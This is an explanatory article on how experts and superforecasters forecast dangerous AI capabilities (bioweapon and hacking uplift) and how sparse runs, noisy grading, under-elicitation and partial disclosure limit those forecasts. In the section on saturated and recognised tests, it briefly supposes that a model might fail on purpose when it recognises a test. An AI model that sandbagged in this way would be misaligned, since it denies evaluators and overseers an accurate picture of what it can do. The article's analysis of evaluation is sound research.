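# Expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities and their reliability when evidence is sparse

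## What is forecast, by whom and for what decision

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates, usually probabilities, of whether an AI system can, or soon will, do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. Developers and governments use them when they must make a decision before better evidence is available. Suppose a developer plans to release a newly trained model in three weeks. In the few tests run so far, the model answered virology questions better than most virologists and wrote plausible laboratory protocols. Nobody has studied an untrained person using it in a laboratory, because that would take months. The developer therefore asks a dozen people how likely the model is to give a novice real help in producing a dangerous pathogen, and their answers range from 2% to 40%. Depending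 on how it interprets these answers, the developer can release the model as it is, add filters that block some biology questions, restrict the model to vetted users, or wait.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced a decision close to this one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, lists the evidence. On one virology test the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Specialists also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts anywhere could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists likened the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether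 a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon, and it applied the safeguards that would be needed if a model could. None of the specialists built a weapon, so each rating rests on a guess about what would happen if someone tried, even though they were rating a model they had in front of them and not forecasting in the usual sense.

### Tests, thresholds and uplift

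The virology test is a capability evaluation, meaning any test of what an AI model can do. It is also a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that lets anyone compare models. A panel of specialists probing a model for a few days is also a capability evaluation, but it isn't a benchmark because another panel would ask different questions.

Results like these inform release decisions through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a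 new kind of weapon with that potential. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

CB-1 depends heavily on the word "significantly" but doesn't quantify it. Other developers have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one company for a threshold that depends on "material uplift" to a non-expert without giving a figure for "material". A panellist who answers 30% to a question worded this way may be unsure about the model or about what the question means, and readers can't tell which from the number.

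Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other tools alone. The comparison matters because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have managed with a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that organisations define the term differently: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK government's AI safety institute uses it for bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means the change in performance from one model version to the next. OpenAI's definition involves no human user, so a forecast of uplift in that sense would not predict how much a model helps people.

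### Who does the forecasting

Domain experts, people with professional knowledge of a subject such as virology or computer security, are the obvious people to ask for forecasts. Asking experts for numbers is much older than modern AI. Nuclear engineers needed the probability of reactor accidents that had hardly ever happened. They split an accident into a chain of steps (a pipe breaks, a pump fails to start, an operator misreads a gauge) and, where they lacked data, asked specialists for the probability of each step. This structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people is called expert elicitation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite the nuclear industry as a precedent and apply the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The analogy is limited because engineers can test hundreds of pumps, whereas Murray and colleagues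 concede that there is very little data on harm that anyone can trace directly to AI.

Another line of research began with doubts about experts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed, often fundamentally, about how the Cold War was going. Over the next two decades, Tetlock collected political experts' predictions, checked them against events, and found that the average expert did little better than crude rules such as assuming no change. But in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, a small share of the volunteers kept beating the rest. Tetlock's team called them superforecasters, a term that now covers generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They make probability forecasts, which give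 the percentage chance of a defined event, and revise them as news comes in.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. They also warn that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. A first biological attack by a novice with a chatbot would be such an event, and no one, including virologists, has a track record of forecasting it.

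Most studies therefore ask both groups, and some accept anyone willing to answer. For a 2025 survey of AI progress, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. AI models now make forecasts too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs many of the studies in this field, launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chance of catastrophes (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Models may be about as good as people at forecasting. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), a margin far too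 small to distinguish from luck.

### Five things a forecast can be about

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by a known outcome under rules fixed in advance. "Can this model help make a weapon?" is too vague to resolve, so someone has to choose a narrower target. Three surveys together cover five kinds of target. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results of the first, the AI Digest survey. The second, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 domain experts and 22 generalist forecasters about biological risk; its figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The third, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*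 (Parry, Williams and colleagues), asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial before it was out.

| Target | Question | Typical forecast | Outcome | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test score | Best score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-contest tasks, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| The date a score is reached | When an AI model will match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
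| A developer's own risk classification | Whether OpenAI will raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025 | 30% | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Measured uplift | Share of novices completing three core laboratory tasks, with AI models and without | 27% with, 12% without | 5.2% with, 6.6% without | Parry and colleagues |
| Harm in the world | Whether a human-caused outbreak will kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028 | 0.3% | Open | Parry and colleagues |

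Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to settle, provided that someone runs the test and publishes the result. Many who forecast Cybench scores thought that developers would be reluctant to report a high score on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what developers would publish. A date forecast gives the same information by predicting when a score will be reached instead of what the score will be at a given time. Date forecasts are awkward to check, because a forecast of 2035 can be proved wrong at any time before then but can't be confirmed until that year.

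A risk classification is a company's decision. The Metaculus version of the cyber question, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, is about whether OpenAI will have reported a system with a score of medium or higher. A forecaster therefore has to predict the model's ability, how cautious the company will be, what it will publish and whether it will keep the risk category. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which left the survey's question about it without an answer. A company may also treat a model as over a threshold without being sure that it is, as Anthropic did with CB-1.

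Measured uplift comes from experiments on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial behind the table. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the models' safety filters off. The result of such a trial depends on the task as much as on the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several uplift studies, including a computer-based study of 57 novices in which access to AI models made answers about four times as accurate.

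Harm requires more than a capable model. Murray and colleagues break it down into how many people would attempt an attack, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. A model may change only one of these. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will have changed society.

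In June 2025, a biologist who had followed the virology test closely could have said correctly that AI models already matched leading virologists on it. She could also have predicted correctly that OpenAI would move a model into its high class for biological risk before the end of the year. She might then have reasoned that novices with these models would do far better in the lab than novices with a search engine. In the trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the group that had the internet but no models. If she was wrong, her mistake was to infer what beginners could do with a model's answers from how well the model answered test questions. Hong and colleagues found that participants struggled to get accurate output for the cloning task in particular, where the models often produced wrong DNA sequences. So few people in either group succeeded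 that the trial could not rule out a large effect. Its margin of error for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times it.

People in the field also confuse these targets. Forecasters underestimated the chance of a "high" classification, and Epoch AI takes OpenAI's move to "high" as showing that they underestimated uplift to non-experts. But the typical forecast was too high for uplift as Hong and colleagues measured it.

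### Accuracy, calibration, directional bias and disagreement

Suppose three people forecast whether a new model will pass each of ten tests, and it passes five. Ines said 50% for every test. Tomas said 90% for the five the model went on to pass and 10% for the other five. Ruth said 20% for every test.

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to what happened, and Tomas is easily the most accurate. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Ines is perfectly calibrated because half of her 50% events happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone who wants to know which tests the model will pass. Tomas is slightly miscalibrated because all of his 90% events happened, though ten questions are too few for this to mean anything. Ruth shows directional bias, a tendency to err on the same side. She expected two passes and there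 were five. If she underestimates every year, readers can start to allow for it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the preceding 18 months, superforecasters and the general public most of all. In the laboratory trial, however, every group overestimated the result, and superforecasters came closest. Their median forecast for novices with AI models was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, while the actual figure was 5.2%. Superforecasters may be better at predicting trials than tests. Or they may expect less of AI in general, which would make their forecasts less accurate on the tests but more accurate in the trial. One trial cannot show which explanation is right.

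Disagreement is the spread of the answers. Ines, Tomas and Ruth said 50%, 90% and 20% for a test that the model went on to pass. Their disagreement was visible before the test, whereas accuracy, calibration and directional bias can only be measured once outcomes are known. On the day of a release decision, the developer can see that its panel's answers range from 2% to 40% but usually cannot tell who is right.

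Forecasts of the same event can differ enormously. Among the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, a quarter put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The range was notably narrower, and the median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters who agree can still all be wrong, however reassuring their agreement is to whoever has to decide, and these forecasts could not yet be checked because 2028 had not happened.

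## How sparse, noisy and partly disclosed evidence limits a forecast

Forecasters who disagree 200-fold about an outbreak usually have very little evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues ran a workshop with 22 experts on estimating AI risk, and in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) they acknowledge that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. The participants also distrusted much of the existing data. Models get the maximum score on a test or detect that they are being tested, and developers may game results or leave them out. Some of these defects lower a forecast, others raise it, and a few only make it less certain, which does little harm if the forecaster notices.

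### Few runs, and runs that fail together

If a developer gives a model 20 attempts at breaking into a test network and all 20 fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. A model with a 14% success rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in its next 20 attempts. The developer would need 59 straight failures to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

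A forecaster who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would now have a best guess of about 4.5%, rather than the limit itself. But anyone who reads the result as proof that the model can't do the task is forecasting too low.

Runs are often not independent, which makes 20 failures weaker evidence. If the 20 runs were five tries at each of four tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does, the developer has only four observations and the limit rises to 53%. If tries at the same task are only partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5, a standard approximation makes the 20 runs equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the limit is about 36%. If one broken tool spoiled every run, the 20 failures count as a single failure and the limit is 95%. Similarly, 20 successes at one task are weak evidence that the model will succeed at the next.

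Some real capability tests include only a few tasks. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's results on four network-hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4 solved two and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, solved none. Sonnet 3.7's true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The results are also weak evidence that Opus 4 is better, because if the two models were equally able, two successes in eight attempts would both be Opus 4's about a fifth of the time.

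The rule for counting a success also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models five tries at each task and counted the task as within reach if at least two succeeded. The rule sensibly screens out flukes, but a model that solves a task one time in seven would meet it only about 15% of the time, and that success rate may be high enough to matter for misuse. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed after one success in ten tries, because a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher with little effort.

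### Noisy scoring

A person, or increasingly another AI model, judges whether each answer is right. If a grader passes 5% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, a model that truly succeeds 2% of the time will appear to succeed 6.5% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 60% of the time will appear to succeed 50%. Such errors exaggerate rare abilities and understate strong ones. More runs don't correct this, because the average converges on the apparent rate rather than the true one.

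Automated graders can also be biased in one direction. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that graders of AI-written clinical notes overlook what the notes leave out. If graders do the same with laboratory protocols, they will pass some that lack a crucial step and make the model look more useful than it is. Results also depend on how much the grader is allowed to reason. With identical instructions, one grader's score on 151 pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669 when it was given a reasoning budget. A forecaster comparing two models' scores could therefore mistake a difference in grading for a difference between the models.

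### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out everything a model can do, and it pushes forecasts down. A tester may withhold a tool that any real user would have, or stop the model too early. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of the stopping point by running the same six models with much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

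| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
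| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely moved when the token budget grew 600-fold, so a lack of tokens probably wasn't limiting the models. The SWE-Bench Pro budget didn't even double, so its small gain doesn't show what a tenfold increase would do. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so those scores are minimums.

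Newer models generally gained more from the extra budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Extending a trend in scores from a fixed, small budget will therefore tend to produce a forecast that not only starts too low but also rises too slowly.

Stein-Perlman collected larger jumps, all from older models:

- Meta reported 5% on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers reached 100% with better elicitation.
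- Google DeepMind raised a score on an AI research task from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.
- Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks where METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had got 0.51. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable.

He describes these as cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be and say nothing about how large it usually is.

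A test can also get more out of a model than a real user would. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right, and scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last one. In half of their main runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct, which nearly doubled the gain from extra tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. A hacker gets this kind of feedback, because an attack on a server works or fails within minutes. Someone growing a virus from a model's instructions may wait weeks to find out whether they worked, so the 15.5-point gain is a poorer guide to biological misuse than to hacking.

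Outsiders can seldom tell how well a developer elicited its model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, records whether researchers describe their prompting but cannot record whether the prompting was good. Developers' promises about elicitation are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 75% for promising to match the effort that real attackers could make, and asks for more detail on the resources it assumes those attackers have.

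### Saturated tests, recognised tests and real tasks

A test is saturated when models are still improving but their scores can't rise any further, which can happen well below 100%. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model gave it a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that when the test's makers ran both models in their recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A forecaster relying on the published result would have seen no progress in virology between the two models.

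A saturated test can neither rule out a danger nor establish one. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had stopped treating one biology benchmark as able to rule out dangerous ability by the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman complains that in its next report the company simply stated that its models were below the threshold. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had also saturated by August 2026. When tests saturate, forecasters must rely on softer evidence, such as surveys of the developer's staff.

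A model that recognises a test may score too low or too high, depending on how it responds. A model that could solve a task half the time, but failed on purpose in the 40% of runs it recognised as tests, would score 30%. A model that had met the questions during training would score too high. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that test recognition weakens assessments of how a model is inclined to behave. The problem is less obvious in tests of ability, because a model can easily behave well in a test but has to hide a skill to fail one on purpose. For dangerous capabilities, test recognition is so far a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to adjust the forecast by a fixed amount.

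The gap between test tasks and real ones usually pushes forecasts up, because tests leave out much of what makes the real task hard. Anthropic reasons that a model that fails one class of hacking puzzles is unlikely to give experts meaningful help with an attack, but that solving them is only a minimum requirement, because real systems run more complex software, are updated often and resist repeated attempts. Failure is therefore much more informative than success, provided that the elicitation was good. Meta's elicitation was poor, and it wrongly took a score of 5% as ruling out danger. Yet Stein-Perlman says that the same model still had no dangerous hacking ability after scoring 100%. A forecaster who corrected the elicitation error but ignored the gap between tests and real tasks would have wrongly concluded that the model was dangerous. Strong test scores also failed to reliably predict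 practical help in the laboratory trial of novices.

Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates can be too low as well as too high if they ignore how attackers, targets and defences interact. A mediocre model may add a lot of risk if it removes the one step that used to stop people from carrying out an attack.

### What developers publish and withhold

Partial disclosure means that a developer publishes some evaluation results and withholds, delays or summarises others. Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Of its 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation,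 or a description of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so typical practice was probably worse.

Google DeepMind's Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on three more. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.) The expert scores were public in other papers, but someone who read only the report could easily have underestimated the model.

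Reporting is thinner on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, four of which have their own safety report.

Later disclosures contain more evidence but are still partial. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Summaries also lose information. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate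 just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public sentence omitted both qualifications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of the time was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

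Evidence can arrive late without anyone deliberately withholding it. The August report also revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for certain traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so its eleven months of silence are not evidence that it hid the problem. Anyone who forecast misuse over that period while assuming that the filters worked everywhere was still wrong.

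Developers also work with newer models than the released ones forecasters see. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the November model scored well above the company's best released model (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

A single disclosure can change the trend that forecasters see. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how badly each of 13 models predicts text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated this before the disclosure. The data come from one company, involve one kind of text and cover only the first stage of training, so they can't be converted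 directly into a forecast of dangerous capabilities.

### How much silence should change a forecast

When a developer publishes nothing about a test, many people assume the result was bad. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows when that assumption is justified. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold. She believes that developers stay silent 50% of the time when a model has crossed and 10% of the time when it hasn't. On these estimates, 30 of 100 such models would have crossed, and developers would be silent about 15 of them. They would also be silent about 7 of the 70 that hadn't crossed. Since 15 of the 22 models they were silent about would have crossed, silence should raise her probability from 30% to about 68%.

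A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold should stay at 30% when its developer is silent, if developers are equally likely to be silent whether or not a model has crossed. If they are silent 10% of the time when a model has crossed and half the time when it hasn't, silence should lower her estimate to about 8%. Silence might be less common after a crossing because developers are then obliged to announce new safeguards, while nobody bothers to write up a dull result.

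The estimate depends heavily on the two rates of silence, and hardly anyone has data on them. In the original example, cutting the first rate from 50% to 20% lowers the estimate from 68% to 46%. Many forecasters wrongly expected laboratories to hide high scores on hacking tests in 2025.

The amount a developer redacts can be evidence of danger, even if its stated reason has nothing to do with hiding danger. Anthropic said its redactions in the METR assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company whose AI is greatly accelerating its research probably has more such information to protect, so heavy redaction would still be some evidence of acceleration. Similarly, a biology report may need more cuts when a model's answers are more hazardous.

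Selective reporting does more damage than silence, because readers don't know that anything is missing. A model with a 14% success rate has a 5% chance of failing all 20 runs. If the developer tests three near-identical versions and publishes only the lowest score, the chance of reporting "0 out of 20" rises to 14%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have developers state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that they tell outside evaluators about internal results, including conflicting ones, even if they only answer yes or no. Forecasters would then have less need to guess why a developer was silent.

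### Missing evidence that would have reassured

Partial disclosure can make a forecast too pessimistic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR (2026) found the survey too small and too coarse to show much, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields. A forecaster who had only the report, and treated its weak argument as a sign of danger,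 would have been too pessimistic about the model.

METR has also read some of the material that developers redacted. It found Anthropic's redactions to a 2025 report on sabotage risk justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. In both cases the developers had agreed to let an outsider see redacted material, and developers that agree to this may be the ones with the least to hide.

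Developers rarely publish training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it and use the estimates to forecast what the next model will do. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

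This is reassuring for anyone who had inferred from the high estimates that Anthropic was training on a vast scale, but alarming for anyone who had counted on the expense of training to keep such models in few hands. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, calls it bad news for international agreements that would work by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more. Because the number was missing, people had overestimated what the models cost to train and underestimated what a smaller budget could achieve.

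Even full access to the evidence would leave forecasters with some uncertainty. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted in the autumn, and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

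## How experts are asked for forecasts and how their answers are combined

When the same evidence has several plausible interpretations, a forecast depends on whom an organisation asks, how it words the question and how it combines the answers. The quickest method is to ask a few colleagues in a meeting. But whoever speaks first or is most senior can sway the others, and two people can interpret the question differently without noticing. Structured procedures for expert elicitation exist largely to prevent these problems.

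The best-known method is Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, a facilitator shares an anonymous summary, and the experts answer again after reading it. In the classic version, the experts have no other contact with each other, and the rounds continue until their answers converge. Researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus, according to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

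The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts talk to one another to share evidence and check whether they all read the question the same way, but they are not asked to agree. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) is a manual written mainly for conservation scientists. SaferAI, an organisation that models AI risks, has since applied the protocol to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

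### The steps of a structured procedure

If the developer whose dozen advisers gave answers from 2% to 40% had used IDEA, it would first have had to decide whom to ask. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by asking 76 people to predict 14 measurements that would be known within months. The measurements were taken on or near Australia's Great Barrier Reef and included the density of a coral-eating starfish at one site. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate. Averaging the answers of a random group of five to nine people usually gave a better estimate than the typical individual's, but averaging the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds did no better than the average small group.

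This suggests the developer should prefer several people with relevant knowledge to one eminent virologist. But a panel on AI-assisted weapons has nothing like the years of monitoring data that reef scientists could draw on. Its members are more likely to rely on the same thin evidence and make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

The developer also needs a question that can be resolved, such as "In a randomised trial of at least 150 people without laboratory experience, finished by the end of 2027, will the share who complete the core tasks be at least ten percentage points higher with this model than with the internet alone?" It should say in advance how it will handle the question if nobody runs such a trial.

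Everyone on the panel then receives the same evidence, though how much to include is a matter of judgement. SaferAI gives its experts as much context as it can, including base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases. Hemming and colleagues supplied past data only where a question would have been unclear without it, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just read.

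In the first round, each expert privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the limits. The limits come first so that experts consider how low or high the answer could be before they commit to a best guess. A virologist asked how many of 100 novices would complete the core tasks might give limits of 10 and 60 and a best guess of 30, with 60% confidence. A colleague might give a range with 90% confidence. To make the two ranges comparable, the analyst rescales both to the same confidence, usually 80%. For the virologist, this means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, so that 10 to 60 becomes roughly 3 to 70.

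Earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues found that letting people choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't eliminate it. In the first round of the reef study, the typical participant's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time. Some researchers drop the fourth number, the confidence level, when the answer is itself a probability. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes this three-part format for forecasting whether other scientists could reproduce a published finding.

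Discussion is most obviously useful for catching misreadings. One participant in the reef study had put the starfish density at 60 and, after rereading the data, corrected it to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. Of the 44 people who changed any best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical person improved about two-thirds of the answers they changed. Group averages gained less, because those that changed moved closer to the truth only about half the time. Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

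The last step is to combine the experts' answers into one. Some protocols ask the group to agree on an answer, and one of these has experts consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. IDEA combines the answers with a formula instead, so no expert has to give way to a colleague.

### A pilot with five usable answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to ask experts how a score on a hacking benchmark relates to the risk of cybercrime. In SaferAI's scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malware. In the pilot, the experts estimated the probability of success for only one step, developing and deploying the malware. The researchers told them that this probability was 25% without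 AI, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

The experts then looked at five hacking-contest problems from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read the material and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

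Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread what they were asked. The experts worked in two separate groups, and the table gives the average final answers of the five whose estimates for all five tasks were published.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three people) | Group B (two people) | All five |
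|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. By the end of 2025, models had solved most of the benchmark, according to published scores.

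The final range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. Members of Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest problems are too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware, which has to cope with many interconnected difficulties, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. On the hardest task, members of one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of the other answered 38%, so the average of 58% falls between the groups and is not close to anyone's answer.

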